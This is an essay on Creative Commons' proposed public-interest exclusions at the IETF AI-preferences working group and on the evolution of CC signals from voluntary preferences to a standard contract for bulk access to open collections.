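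Where signals have no legal force, a library may do the same things under either text, but the choice of text can affect how confident its lawyers feel. At the April meeting a participant called Lila, apparently Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive, wanted to keep an illustrative list because libraries and universities avoid risk and need to know that the usual exceptions still hold. Badii and colleagues make a related point, that an opt-out leaves the recipient to work out whether a use is permitted. A large platform has the resources to do this, but a small operator often doesn't. Clear exclusions would reduce that work, though CC's undefined terms would still leave some of it to the recipient.

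The difference could be larger in the EU. If a court treated "train-ai=n" as a reservation under Article 4 of the copyright directive, it might use the standard to decide what the site had reserved. A library whose project fell outside the separate exception for scientific research could then argue that the reservation did not apply to it. No court has considered this argument, and a judge might care more about what the site's owner meant. An exclusion also could not give these users any permission that copyright law requires, because the IETF has no rights in the assets to license, although Zehta's statement that they "can use the assets" sounds like a licence.

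Exclusions in a vocabulary of preferences would also not help an archive that can't reach the pages, which may be the more pressing problem for archives. Badii and colleagues report that defences against bots inadvertently kept the 2024 End of Term Archive from crawling some US government websites, and that some providers of such defences treat Common Crawl's crawler like those of AI companies.

CC's claim about balance is weaker than its claim about certainty. A site owner who objected to training by anyone, including universities, could not say so in the standard vocabulary. CC's 2024 position paper had counted such people among the creators it wanted to serve. In its May 2026 post, CC also said licensors worried about sensitive knowledge being stripped of its original context. Under the exclusion, a heritage institution analysing a community's recordings could strip them of that context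 whatever preference the community had stated. Article 3 of the directive similarly overrides owners for scientific research, but a legislature made that choice.

### Who should decide what serves the public

Publishers had objected to much less than CC was asking for. In September 2025 Needham, of the BBC, asked the group to delete even the list of examples, arguing that policymakers should settle such questions and that the answers may differ between countries. Needham did not object to the general statement that other priorities can justify ignoring a preference. The BBC also shared CC's worry about the "automated processing" category, which Needham thought could harm uses unrelated to AI.

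Zehta proposed the exclusions in Toronto, arguing in part that one list would save the group from having to protect the same uses separately in every category. The IETF minutes record that a participant named Glenn "strongly opposed" the exclusions. Glenn argued that making exceptions resembling a licence, or setting policy on access to the internet, went beyond the group's charter. Andrew Sullivan had already cautioned against trying to specify every possible exception.

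Glenn's objection about the charter has force, but the working group already judges which uses deserve protection whenever it defines a category. It allowed translation in search results for the sake of accessibility, and it exempted classifiers partly to spare harmless tools. Those choices concern kinds of use, whereas two of CC's exclusions would have engineers decide which kinds of organisation deserve special treatment. National laws differ on that question, and a crawler can't easily check the answer. The objection is therefore much stronger against those two exclusions than against the one for detecting malicious content.

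Other critics think the whole project endangers the public interest. Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, argued in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (Kahle, 2025) that the group should add no AI terms to robots.txt, because governments might then write them into law. In Kahle's experience, the file often doesn't reflect a site's policy even now. A deputy librarian of Congress once tried and failed to remove a robots.txt exclusion covering public-domain material on the Library's own website.

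Badii and colleagues, one of whom works at the Internet Archive, would limit the group more than CC would, though they don't call for it to stop. They argue that publishers and AI developers have dominated the discussion, that a platform shouldn't set preferences for the millions of people whose work it hosts, and that the IETF exists to make systems work together, not to protect anyone's business model. They propose that end users should be able to use ordinary commercial tools for any lawful activity, "regardless of preferences to the contrary". CC's draft cites their work but protects fewer uses. For example, their principle would let someone at a for-profit firm have a chatbot summarise a report whose publisher had refused AI use, which none of CC's exclusions would cover.

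The sharpest public criticism came on 17 June 2026 from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites and threaten publishers' income, but argues that the proposed standards would give site operators a veto over journalism, archiving, accessibility tools and research. The article covers both AIPREF and Web Bot Auth, another IETF group, which is developing cryptographic ways for sites to identify crawlers. The warning about automatic blocking applies much more to Web Bot Auth, because a preference signal blocks nobody and the AIPREF group has deliberately separated access to a page from its later use. EFF's warning that preferences could become legally binding in some countries is better founded.

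CC shares much of EFF's concern about archives and researchers, but it accepts that creators should have an opt-out and tries to limit the opt-out's scope. The exclusions would not have met EFF's objection even if the group had adopted them in full. They would not have protected a for-profit newspaper's investigation or a price-comparison service, although EFF gives both journalism and comparison shopping as examples of what automated access makes possible.

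### What became of the proposal

Suresh Krishnan, one of the chairs, judged in April that a minimal text had broader support than CC's approach. On the last day of the meeting, participants agreed that cautious organisations needed to know that the vocabulary did not override existing exceptions. They also wanted the document to stay strictly neutral, so that it would not seem to grant a licence or remove an exception. Two of them agreed to draft a simpler passage on public-interest uses such as archiving and accessibility.

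In version -06, from late April, Keller and Thomson replaced the list of priorities and the four examples with a one-sentence statement that some considerations may take precedence over preferences, "especially when taking the public interest into account". In version -07, from August, they removed that sentence and wrote instead that the specification does not address what might justify following or not following a preference. Version -08 keeps this wording, so public-interest users now have less support in the text than they had before CC made its proposal.

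The definitions include some of what CC wanted. They leave out non-generative models, which protects most upload filters, and allow translation in search results, which helps some readers who need translation. Zehta took part in the discussions of both points, but so did several others, and there is no evidence that either change came from CC's draft. Archives and not-for-profit researchers, whose proposed exclusions depended on who they were, gained nothing comparable.

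Zehta had also shortened CC's own text. Zehta's 6 April version kept the paragraph on priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, as a fallback for uses outside the four exclusions, but the 22 April revision contains only the exclusions. That revision was due to expire on 24 October 2026, and there is no sign that CC renewed it.

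## How CC signals changed from stated preferences to a contract

CC designed CC signals for stewards (the people and institutions that maintain collections) who don't want to refuse AI developers but want something back from them. When CC announced the framework on 25 June 2025, the signals were preferences that depended mostly on developers' goodwill. By November 2026 it was preparing a standard contract.

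### The 2025 proposal

In the Creative Commons proposal, a "declaring party" specifies how machines should use a collection. That party may be the copyright holder, or a library or online community that holds other people's work. If a collection has many authors, the declaring party must coordinate with them on which signal to use. CC did not prescribe how, and it asked the public whose preferences should count.

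The declaring party picks a scope, such as generative AI training, from the categories in the IETF's drafts. It then picks one of four signals:

| Signal | Code | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | cr | Give credit appropriate to the method, means and context of the use |
| Credit + Direct Contribution | cr-dc | Also support the declaring party, with money or in kind |
| Credit + Ecosystem Contribution | cr-ec | Also support the wider ecosystem that the developer benefits from, with money or in kind |
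| Credit + Open | cr-op | Also use an open AI system, for example one that meets the Open Source AI Definition |

The developer works out the amount of either kind of contribution through a "good faith valuation" of its use of the material and its financial means. CC warned stewards not to treat direct contributions as a business model, or even as a reliable way to recover costs. In *Introducing CC Signals* (2025), CC's general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, wrote that "a single preference, uniquely expressed, is inconsequential in the machine age." CC therefore kept the list short so that many stewards could unite behind the same few demands.

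Each signal has a version for people and a version for machines. The version for people, called the "declaration", explains in plain language what the declaring party has asked for. It varies with the scope and with whether that party has authority over the copyright. CC had not decided whether declarations would ever serve as legal documents. The version for machines, called the "content usage expression", is the line of code a crawler reads.

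Suppose a city archive has scanned 50,000 letters and wants credit and an ecosystem contribution from anyone who trains a generative model on them. In the syntax of Creative Commons' *cc-signals* (2025), the project's code repository, the archive's robots.txt would contain these lines:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Usage: train-genai=n;exceptions=cc-cr-ec
Allow: /
```

The second line refuses generative training, then makes an exception for developers who meet the signal's terms. A developer who wants to use the letters would have to:

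1. Cite the archive's dataset as training data, which is the minimum CC expected for credit.
2. Estimate a fair contribution, given how much it uses the letters and what it can afford.
3. Give that amount to the ecosystem. Paying for free handwriting-recognition software that many archives use would presumably count.

Nobody checks the estimate, and the archive itself may receive nothing. The line doesn't cover a chatbot that looks up a letter to answer a question. To cover that, the archive would need a second expression for AI use, which would require the chatbot's answer to link to the collection. The line is also out of date, since the IETF group's September 2026 vocabulary uses the label "train-ai" instead.

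CC thought the signal might have legal effect in some countries if the archive owned the copyright in the letters. If the copyright has expired or belongs to the writers' heirs, the signal is only a request. CC described the framework as "more like defining manners for machines" than creating new property rights.

### Would developers comply?

Creative Commons accepted that there were "many reasons to be cynical", but gave three reasons to expect developers to take part. Robots.txt had worked imperfectly for years as a statement of norms. People mostly comply with CC licences voluntarily, and lawsuits over them are rare. Developers also need people to keep publishing, because models trained on a shrinking web would become less accurate and less current. CC thought small firms, nonprofits and academics would suffer most, since they can't afford to license data instead.

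None of the three is very strong. In October 2026 CC's chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, and Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge cited a report that 30% of web scrapes violate explicit robots.txt instructions (Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*). As CC conceded, the threat of a copyright claim backs the licences but often would not back the signals. The argument from self-interest has a free-rider problem, because a company that contributes bears the whole cost while every developer benefits if people keep sharing. The companies with the most to give can also best afford licensing deals if the commons shrinks.

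CC heard similar doubts from hundreds of creators, librarians, technologists and lawyers, and summarised them on 27 August 2025 in *We Asked, You Answered*. Many thought asking politely would not work on companies that already ignored copyright and robots.txt. Some said CC was putting AI companies ahead of creators and making training look legitimate. Others asked why there was no opt-out, or whom the signals were for.

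*Why CC Signals* (2025) had already responded on opt-outs in July. It said that anyone who wants to refuse entirely can use the IETF's standard, and that the signals are for people who want to keep sharing "with some terms attached". In August, CC denied having taken the AI companies' side and admitted that it was unclear who the signals were for. It had designed them for holders of large open datasets, then put them in a format that anyone with a website could use, and the result did not meet individual creators' needs. None of the next steps CC listed dealt with enforcement, the objection that later changed the project most.

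Commentators were milder. The developer Manton Reece, in *CC signals* (2025), read the signals as exceptions to an IETF opt-out and planned to support them in the blogging service Micro.blog once they were stable. Reece's blog is under CC BY and would presumably need no signal, since Reece asks only for attribution when someone republishes a post. Stefaan Verhulst, in *A New Social Contract for AI*, welcomed the signals as "soft governance" that could fill gaps left by inconsistent copyright laws. Verhulst contrasted them with a "social license", under which communities collectively set and enforce the conditions for reusing data about them. CC's proposal, by contrast, told declaring parties to consult their communities but gave those communities no power if they weren't consulted.

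### From preferences to enforceable terms

CC had planned to launch an alpha version in November 2025, but in its December update it described two pilots instead. One was with Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, where CC wanted to test "some measure of legal enforceability" and find out which signals affected developers' behaviour most. The other was with the RSL Collective, whose standard lets rightsholders publish machine-readable licensing terms. CC wanted that standard to include both payments to individual rightsholders and contributions to the commons as a whole.

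CC stopped relying on stated preferences alone in April 2026. In *Update on CC Signals* (2026), it reported consistent feedback that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power". It had considered adding AI conditions to the CC licences but decided against it. The licences do not allow extra restrictions on uses outside copyright and related rights. CC's trademark policy also does not let anyone present a work as CC-licensed after adding restrictions, because people rely on every CC BY work carrying the same terms. CC's licensors disagree too much about AI for one set of conditions to suit them all. A separate tool would let CC experiment without disturbing the existing licences.

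In May, Creative Commons published a plan for a tool that sets conditions on access to open collections. Heavy bulk users might face more conditions, and public-interest uses would face none. CC also set out to raise $5 million for the next version of the signals.

A workshop in London then brought together policy, legal and technical experts, some of whom disagreed about AI developers' use of open content. In its July report, *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals*, CC described "clear momentum" for legal tools but acknowledged dissenters. It also warned that a tool built to satisfy creators could go too far and harm the commons. CC therefore narrowed the project to a small group of stewards who would test the tool before any general release.

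On 2 and 3 November CC met open knowledge organisations in Chicago to refine the first legal tool. *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026) describes the tool as a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to a collection, for example through an API or a dataset download. CC plans to release a public alpha in early 2027. CC will start with stewards of CC-licensed and public domain material, but any organisation offering bulk access could use the contract, however its content is licensed.

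Participants in the meeting included the Wikimedia Foundation, The Conversation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, MIT Open Learning, the Munch Museum and Civic News Company. Several organisations at the meeting are exploring early adoption. The choice of bulk access reflects the first phase of a needs assessment, in which stewards told CC that large-scale automated access, mostly by commercial AI developers, was putting unsustainable demands on their resources.

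CC is still pursuing norms as well as a contract. In a November presentation, CC's Shanna Hollich presented the contract alongside work on the IETF preferences and on best practices for attribution (Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*). That month CC still promised "a spectrum of preferences" on its project page, *CC Signals*, so a steward reading it could easily have missed the change.

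### Attribution and SourceConnection

In May 2026 Creative Commons announced that attribution, which had been a preference in the first version of CC signals, "must be a requirement". The 2025 proposal already included credit in every signal, so the change is that CC now wants terms it can enforce. Enforceable terms make it more important to define what a developer is able to do.

Attribution is easiest when a system retrieves a document before answering. *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a paper by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan that CC published in July, describes how Anthropic's Claude splits the retrieved material into chunks, gives each one an identifier, and turns the identifiers of chunks that support its claims into links. The paper also cites a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models had no attribution at all. Even a correct link shows only that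 a source supports a claim, and the model may also have relied on other sources.

Crediting a dataset used in training is also feasible, within limits. Creative Commons' March 2026 brief, *Attribution & AI Outputs*, points out that a developer can name a defined dataset or list the domains it crawled. But a list of millions of addresses means little to most readers, and the developer may know only the address of a page that combines an article, readers' comments and an agency's photograph.

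Tracing an answer back to specific training documents is much harder. Hardinges and Bejan describe "influence functions", which estimate how an output would change if a document had been missing from the training data. An exact calculation uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of the model's parameters. For a model with 3 trillion parameters, that is 9 × 10²⁴ entries, far too many to store. Existing approximations need less computation, but they quickly become unreliable as models grow, and different methods can give conflicting results for the same document. Even if a method finds the right document, there may be no record of who wrote it.

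CC's statements on attribution do not quite match. In May it argued that poor attribution is a result of design choices, not a "technical inevitability". In November Harris wrote that with current language models it generally isn't possible to trace a training source to a specific response. The May argument is convincing for retrieval, where some systems already give good citations. For training, it is more a hope about how developers might build future models.

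SourceConnection is CC's attempt to handle the harder case. Ordinary attribution connects an identifiable work to its creator. Hollich explains that training usually breaks this connection, and that SourceConnection aims instead to make connections to sources "more transparent". If a model trained on the city archive's letters answers a question about wartime rationing, nobody may be able to tell which letter shaped the answer, but the developer could still disclose that the training data included the archive's collection. This would resemble the minimum credit in the 2025 proposal. However, Hollich gives only the aim, and a contract would need a specific duty that a steward could check.

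Such a duty would not solve stewards' money problems. As Hardinges and Bejan put it, attribution is "necessary but insufficient", since a library can receive full credit while crawlers overwhelm its servers.

### Copies that the contract doesn't reach

Suppose the archive offers its letters through an API under CC's contract, and one AI company signs. A second company scrapes the same letters from the archive's public website, and a third downloads a copy that a researcher has posted elsewhere. The contract binds only the company that signed it. If the letters are in the public domain, the archive has no copyright claim against the other two. If they are under CC BY, the licence already permits the copying, with attribution where the licence requires it.

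The archive could try to stop copies spreading by forbidding the signatory to republish the dataset, but an open licence allows republishing. In August 2026 CC was considering whether to combine contract with copyright law to give the signals legal force, according to *The Prodigious Value of Sharing Heritage*, its article for museums, libraries and archives. Copyright could apply to people who never signed the contract, but it would help least with the openly licensed and public domain material that CC is starting with.

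The contract therefore depends on offering something better than a free copy. One precedent is the Wikimedia Foundation's deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Perplexity and Mistral AI, announced in January 2026 and reported in *Wikipedia signs AI training deals with Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon* (Edwards, 2026). These companies had previously scraped Wikipedia, and now pay for an API that supplies its 65 million articles faster and in greater volume than the free APIs. The foundation did not disclose the prices.

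Those deals show that developers will sign a contract for content they can get free, as long as the service is worth having. Wikipedia's articles change constantly, so developers need a steady supply of updates, an advantage many stewards lack. The archive's letters don't change, so one download is enough. To get companies to sign, the archive might have to limit bulk copying from its website, and it would then need another way to give researchers access. CC promises to preserve public-interest access, but somebody will have to decide who qualifies, a problem that CC's exclusions also raised at the IETF.

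### Conditions on open collections

The CC licences limit what a steward can put in the contract. The summary of an older licence, Creative Commons' *Attribution 3.0 Unported*, includes a "No additional restrictions" term, which bars people who reuse a work from adding legal terms that take away freedoms the licence gives. A library holding other people's CC BY articles is one such reuser. It could probably charge for a fast connection, because that is a condition on its own service. A clause banning anyone from training a closed model on the articles would restrict the use of the works themselves, and looks much harder to reconcile with the licence. The "open" signal of 2025 would have this problem if CC turned it into a contract term.

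Contract conditions on public domain works don't contradict a licence, since those works have none, but they do conflict with CC's principles. Creative Commons holds that expanding copyright is not the solution, and that facts and ideas "should be free for everyone to use". A contract doesn't expand copyright, since it binds only the parties. But if most stewards adopted it, developers might face conditions on public domain material almost everywhere they could get it in bulk.

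CC has raised this difficulty itself. In September 2026, Tumadóttir asked in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* how boundaries around shared knowledge would differ from enclosure, closing off what had been open to all. Part of CC's answer is that openness was never absolute. Its heritage article describes openness as a means to an end. CC also reported from discussions with African practitioners that "the new open" may be "intentionally less frictionless".

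Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, gives a better answer. She argues that the danger is that AI companies will drain the resources of the projects that produce open knowledge, not that more people will reach that knowledge through AI. Her argument supports asking heavy users to help pay for servers and staff, but it gives much less support to conditions on what a developer may do with the text afterwards.

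Macpherson and Tumadóttir distinguish two kinds of enclosure. In "extractive enclosure", dominant technology companies treat shared knowledge as free raw material and secure the best data through exclusive deals. In "defensive enclosure", publishers and other rightsholders respond with blocks, lawsuits and restrictive licences. Macpherson and Tumadóttir warn that the two together could produce a bargain that suits large AI developers and rightsholders and shuts out everyone else. CC's contract could contribute to this outcome if only large companies could afford its terms. The 2025 proposal scaled contributions to a developer's means, and a similar clause in the contract would reduce the risk.

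CC acknowledges that the disagreement within the open movement may be "irreconcilable". In its April update, it wrote that some people see any tool for controlling AI uses beyond copyright as "a betrayal", while others see one as "an imperative". CC argues that conditional access is sometimes better than no access. That is persuasive for institutions such as the National Library of the Netherlands, which has restricted access in response to AI, according to CC's heritage article. It is less persuasive for a museum that still offers its whole collection as a free download, because the contract would add conditions that nobody faces today.
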